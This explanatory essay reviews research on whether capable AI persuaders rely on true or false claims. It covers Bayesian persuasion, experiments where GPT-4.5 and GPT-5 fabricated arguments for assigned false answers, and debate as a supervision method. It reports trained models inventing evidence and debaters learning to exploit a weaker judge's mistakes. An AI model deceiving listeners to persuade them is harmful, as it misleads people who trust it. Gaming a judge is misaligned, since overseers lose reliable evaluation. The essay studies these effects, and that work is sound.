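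There is no sign that GPT-4.5 was less accurate because it was more willing to lie. It scored 57 for honesty on MASK and GPT-4o scored 60, a difference within the margin of error. If the two models were also equally willing to lie when persuading, GPT-4.5's lower accuracy must have come from something else, such as guessing when it lacked the facts.

OpenAI's models since the second half of 2025 look different. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b were honest under pressure, GPT-5.2 mostly would not promote conspiracy theories, and 96% of GPT-5.6 Terra's claims about political issues were accurate. The same training could have produced all of these results, which would help explain why Terra is an exception to the tradeoff. But this is only a guess, because the results come from four models and three tests.

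Costello and colleagues have put their conversations online, so other researchers could test the newer models more directly. They could collect every false claim that Claude, Grok and Gemini made in support of the theories and ask the same model, in a new conversation, whether each claim is true. The share that each model rejects would show how often it had argued for something it could recognize as false.

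## Whether more capable persuaders will rely on true arguments or false ones

A model that can recognise a false claim could leave it out. Whether it does depends partly on which claims persuade people, because training for persuasion favours whatever persuades. If true claims are more persuasive than false ones, capable persuaders should become more accurate without being told to. If the two are equally persuasive, accuracy will depend on how many true claims a persuader can draw on and on what its developer asks of it.

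### Arguments for and against a truth advantage

Stronger models know more, and one that knows how twenty real free-bus schemes turned out has little need to invent another.

True conclusions tend to have more good evidence behind them, and the evidence fits together. Someone arguing for a false conclusion has to explain away contrary facts without contradicting themselves. A listener who catches a false claim may stop believing the rest. That risk should matter more to a company whose chatbot talks to the same customers every day than to someone running an anonymous campaign account.

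These arguments predict a truth advantage, meaning that the same persuader shifts people's views further when arguing for a true conclusion than for a false one. The term applies only to conclusions that are true or false. Whether the UK should make local buses free is partly a question of values, so a persuader's honesty on that issue can be judged only by its individual claims.

More capable persuaders may not rely more on true arguments. Few people interrupt a conversation to look up a figure, and people often ask chatbots about things they know little about, so an invented figure sounds much like a real one. Skill at argument also helps with false conclusions, since a better persuader finds the one study that supports a weak case and prepares for the obvious objection. It may even help false conclusions more, because a mediocre advocate can already make a decent case for a true one. If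 so, the persuasive advantage of true conclusions would shrink as models improved.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often listeners notice a false claim, and what the persuader loses when they do.

### When the true claims run out

A small model shows why greater knowledge doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in the table are invented. Suppose a persuader has T usable true claims on an issue and makes n claims in a conversation. It uses the true ones first and makes up the rest. If n is no larger than T, none of its claims are false. Once n exceeds T:

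false share = 1 − T/n

| Persuader | T | n | False claims | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Knows twice as much, makes twice as many claims | 16 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Knows twice as much, makes three times as many claims | 16 | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| Knows three times as much, makes twice as many claims | 24 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Greater capability lowers the false share of a model's claims only if the number of true claims grows faster than the total. If both double, accuracy stays the same, but the listener hears twice as many false claims.

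In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and tuning. The average persuasive effect would rise from 9.4 points to 15.9, the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.1, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16.0% to 29.7%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 5 accurate claims and 1 inaccurate one in an average conversation, against 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate in the most persuasive setup. The number of accurate claims would increase, but the total number of claims would increase faster.

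The model is too simple to fit the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Under the information prompt, GPT-4o made about 25 claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, so by the formula T was about 15 or 16. Under the other prompts it made fewer than ten claims per conversation, so all of them should have been true, but 22% were inaccurate. GPT-4o must also have made mistakes for reasons other than running out of true claims.

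Adding a constant error rate of 22% fixes this. If T is 20 and 22% of those claims are wrong, 25 claims would include 15.6 accurate ones, or 62%. The good fit isn't evidence for the model, because two adjustable numbers can always be made to fit two observations. The model does separate how much the persuader knows from how careful it is with each claim, and a developer could improve either. GPT-5.6 Terra was clearly careful, but nobody has pushed it to 25 or 40 claims per conversation to see when it runs out of accurate ones.

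### Persuading with true statements only

A persuader can also gain by choosing which truths to tell. In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much someone who never lies can gain by controlling what a listener learns. Their theory is known as Bayesian persuasion, and their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

The judge starts out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works and updates by Bayes' rule.

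Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. If the investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones, which adds another 30. The judge then knows that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The prosecutor wins 60 cases, although both the prosecutor and the judge know that only 30 defendants are guilty.

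The judge's average belief stays at the original 0.3, since it is 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in the other 40. The prosecutor gains only because the judge has to make a yes-or-no decision and the investigation raises the judge's belief just enough to convict in as many cases as possible. If the outcome were the judge's average rating on a 0–100 scale, as in the persuasion experiments, this prosecutor would gain nothing.

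That makes the example a poor description of Ruth's case, because she doesn't know how the model picked its facts. Suppose there are ten equally good facts about free buses, five on each side, and the model tells her only the five in favour. A listener who knew this would discount them, but Ruth may treat them as a fair sample and move much too far. This is paltering, as in the conspiracy experiments, and the persuader's claim accuracy is 100%. The models in the 2025 study moved people towards both left-leaning and right-leaning policies, which would be hard if listeners fully allowed for how the facts were selected.

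In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tested whether models persuade as the theory describes. One model tried to move another, Llama 3.1 8B, towards a claim drawn from human debates, and the listener chose its stance from a fixed set. Stronger persuaders such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted the listener's stance considerably more than weaker ones and adapted what they disclosed as the conversation went on. Reinforcement learning made Llama 3.2 3B nearly as persuasive as the large models, and the improvement carried over to other listening models.

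This is weaker evidence for persuasion by honest selection than it first appears. The persuader's reward did not depend on whether its claims were true, as in Wei and colleagues' simulated trials. The listeners were also models. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the transcripts, and their judgments suggested that the listeners' changes of mind were broadly reasonable, but nobody tried to persuade the reviewers.

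### What false claims cost a persuader

The theory of selection matters most if listeners punish lies. Evidence from political persuasion suggests that they mostly don't, in which case a persuader has less need to be careful.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study compared models with human experts using 13 groups of conversations, each with either human or model persuaders. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This suggests that false claims helped persuade too, because leaving them out of the count should otherwise have improved the prediction. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect.

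Thirteen groups is a small sample, though, and nobody randomly assigned the number of false claims. An automated fact-checker also classified the claims as accurate or inaccurate, and its errors would make the count of accurate claims a weaker predictor of persuasion even if only true claims persuaded people.

Participants in that study rated how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up", but these ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Their sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Participants were unlikely to check claims because the models replied instantly and at length, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to retype anything they wanted to look up. People reading at home might check more, but they would also have less reason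 to read carefully.

Noticing that a model is often wrong may do little to stop people from following it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants had five conversations with a model and never learned the right answers. People whose advisor had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row rated it as wrong somewhat more often than people whose advisor had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). In the fifth conversation, they followed it about as often (89% against 90%).

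*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings that models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone may have instructed them to persuade. One version also told participants which side the model was on. Such warnings can reduce persuasion without giving true arguments an advantage over false ones, because people who trust the chatbot less may also discount its true claims.

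A rough calculation shows how often listeners would have to notice. Suppose that an additional claim adds g points to the persuasive effect, that a listener recognises a false one with probability q, and that the persuader then loses L points. A false claim pays when:

(1 − q) × g > q × L

In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If a false claim instead loses 3 points when a listener catches it, false claims still increase persuasion on average as long as listeners catch fewer than about 9% of them. The 3-point figure is a guess, because nobody has measured this loss.

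Each additional claim also adds less persuasion as the number of claims grows. In the expert study, persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. If claims account for all of the 4.2 points that the models lost when limited to 12 claims, one additional claim adds 0.3 points at 12 claims and only 0.1 at the usual 37. At 0.1 points, lying stops helping the persuader once listeners catch about 3% of false claims. So the more claims a persuader already makes, the less it gains from inventing another, and even weak checking could discourage it.

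Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study includes the only experiment that tried to add false claims to political arguments on purpose. They gave some participants a version of Llama 3.1 405B told to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 points higher and the persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, though the difference in persuasion could easily be chance (p = .157). Across all the study's conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no positive association with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

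Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a byproduct of persuading with many facts, not a cause of the persuasion. That is plausible, but the fabrication test was very weak because it raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Even if false claims were very persuasive, a change that small would probably not have had a detectable effect. A better test would make at least a third of the claims false while keeping their number, length and style the same.

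Controlling for the total number of claims compares a false claim with a true one, so a null result doesn't show that false claims are useless. We would see the same result if the two persuaded equally well. In that case, a persuader would gain nothing by replacing true claims with false ones, but it would have no reason to stop when it ran out of true ones. True claims run out quickly when the conclusion is false, which is probably why requiring accuracy made GPT-4o much less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories.

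### A direct test of the truth advantage

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, measures the truth advantage with questions that have a right answer. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and was explicitly allowed to give false information. The advisor succeeded if the participant ended up choosing the assigned answer.

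The researchers used GPT-4.5 as the advisor in the first three experiments. In the fourth, some participants had GPT-5 as their advisor and others had a human. The table shows how often advisors succeeded with participants who had initially disagreed with them.

| Conversations | Arguing for the true answer | Arguing for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, experiment 1, questions people were unsure about | 76% | 82% |
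| GPT-4.5, each person's first conversation in experiments 1 and 2 | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-5, experiment 4, final conversation | 78% | 63% |
| Human advisors, experiment 4, final conversation | 65% | 33% |

The last two rows have attracted the most attention because the truth advantage is 32 points for people and 15 for GPT-5. The human advantage is statistically significant (p = .001) and GPT-5's falls just short (p = .060), but the difference between them is not significant (p = .271). Only 263 people made a final decision, and by a rough calculation the 17-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that models have a smaller truth advantage than people.

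GPT-5 beat the human advisors by 13 percentage points when arguing for a true answer and by 30 when arguing for a false one. If the difference is real, it fits the sceptics' expectation that skill helps a bad case more than a good one. It may also reflect how poorly people argue for answers they know are wrong. Human advisors did worst when they had to argue for a false answer after answering the question correctly themselves, succeeding only 26% of the time.

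Across 677 pooled conversations, models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. Nearly all of the gap came from people who had been confident. The estimated advantage of arguing for the true answer was about 1 point for someone who was 50% confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. Confident people resisted when they were right, but when they were wrong they were nearly as easy to persuade as anyone else.

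So the truth advantage depended on what the listener already knew. Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage when listeners were unsure, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. Even among answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

The advantage of true answers also appeared only in conversation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. Without feedback on earlier answers, they accepted false hints slightly more often than true ones (32% against 25%), whereas conversations succeeded 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones. Having to defend a false answer seems to expose it.

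In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say when it was half the size it reached on day 10. The right answer is day 9, because it doubles once more after that. When told to argue for day 5, GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of conversations. Overall, the models conceded in 8% of conversations when they argued for a false answer and in only 1 of 1,467 when they argued for a true one. Without the few concessions, the truth advantage in the pooled data falls just short of statistical significance (p = .053).

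GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some questions by then, including the one about sourdough, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer. If newer models follow instructions more strictly, listeners will lose one protection against false arguments, which is that the model making them sometimes concedes.

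The transcripts are also the best available evidence on what kind of arguments a capable persuader uses. The models made a false statement in 7% of conversations when arguing for the true answer and in 94% when arguing for the false one. When defending false answers, GPT-5 was no more truthful than GPT-4.5 (they made false statements in 96% and 97% of conversations on comparable questions), and it made misleading statements more often (84% against 66%). When arguing for true answers, GPT-5 made a false statement in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for the human advisors. The models used true arguments when they had a good case and made up arguments when they didn't, as the formula with T and n would predict.

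Advisors almost never misled people with true statements alone. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement and no false one, although the transcript coders often disagreed about what counts as misleading. Misleading people by selecting true facts is much easier on political issues than on questions like the sourdough one, where hardly any true facts favour the wrong answer.

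Jones and colleagues caution that the advantage may not come from truth itself. The true answer was also the one the models would have given if asked neutrally, so they may argue better for whatever they already lean towards. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports such an effect on subjective questions, where neither side is true. If that explains the result, training a model to lean towards a falsehood would reverse the advantage. The human results are a little more encouraging, because people arguing for the true answer did about as well when they had got the question wrong themselves (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

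The study also did not pay participants for correct answers, measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation and used one model at a time. Its first three experiments recruited students at a single American university. Its questions had little to do with politics, where people may resist a true claim because it threatens their side.

### What an opponent changes

In these experiments, people heard only one side. The prosecutor's gain in the example above also depends on there being no defence lawyer. If the defence could order a perfect test for each of the 60 defendants whom the investigation incriminated, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty ones. An opponent can supply facts that the persuader left out, which fact-checking the persuader's own claims would not reveal.

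An opponent can also expose false claims. In the earlier calculation, a false claim worth 0.3 points helped the persuader only if listeners caught fewer than about 9% of such claims. If an opponent raised that share to 20%, each false claim would lose the persuader about 0.4 points on average. But an opponent helps listeners only if they can tell a sound objection from an unsound one. An opponent with a bad case can attack true claims with invented evidence, and a listener who believes both sides equally is no better off than before.

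Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

In the best-known test, by Khan and colleagues in 2024, debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, where nobody argues back, better persuaders had a smaller truth advantage, according to Jones and colleagues' account of the results.

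Later results are less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which the debaters had no such private information. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

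Carro and colleagues then ran their own test with 507 people and eight model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy and "mirror life". Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028). With a single advocate, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. We would expect this if Claude argued equally well for true and false answers, because a judge who always follows an advocate that is wrong half the time will be right half the time.

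Guessing could account for about half of the improvement after debate. There were only two answers, so judges who learned nothing but lost confidence in their first answer and guessed would have risen from 41.3% to about 50% accuracy. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which would give the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so the judges may not have done better than chance. A larger study that started both groups at the same accuracy would be more convincing.

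The debates most helped people who had been less confident at the start. Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage for such people with a single persuader, so adding an opposing persuader may help most when listeners are least able to protect themselves.

Without any planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance (p = .068). When several copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in panels of different models. A developer who trains persuaders against a single model judge, or several copies of one, could therefore reward false arguments.

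This matters for training because a model can face an opponent in training even if its eventual listeners never hear from one. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained invented evidence when nobody was there to contradict them. According to Carro and colleagues' review, researchers have since trained models in mathematical reasoning through debates judged by a weaker model. The models' answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
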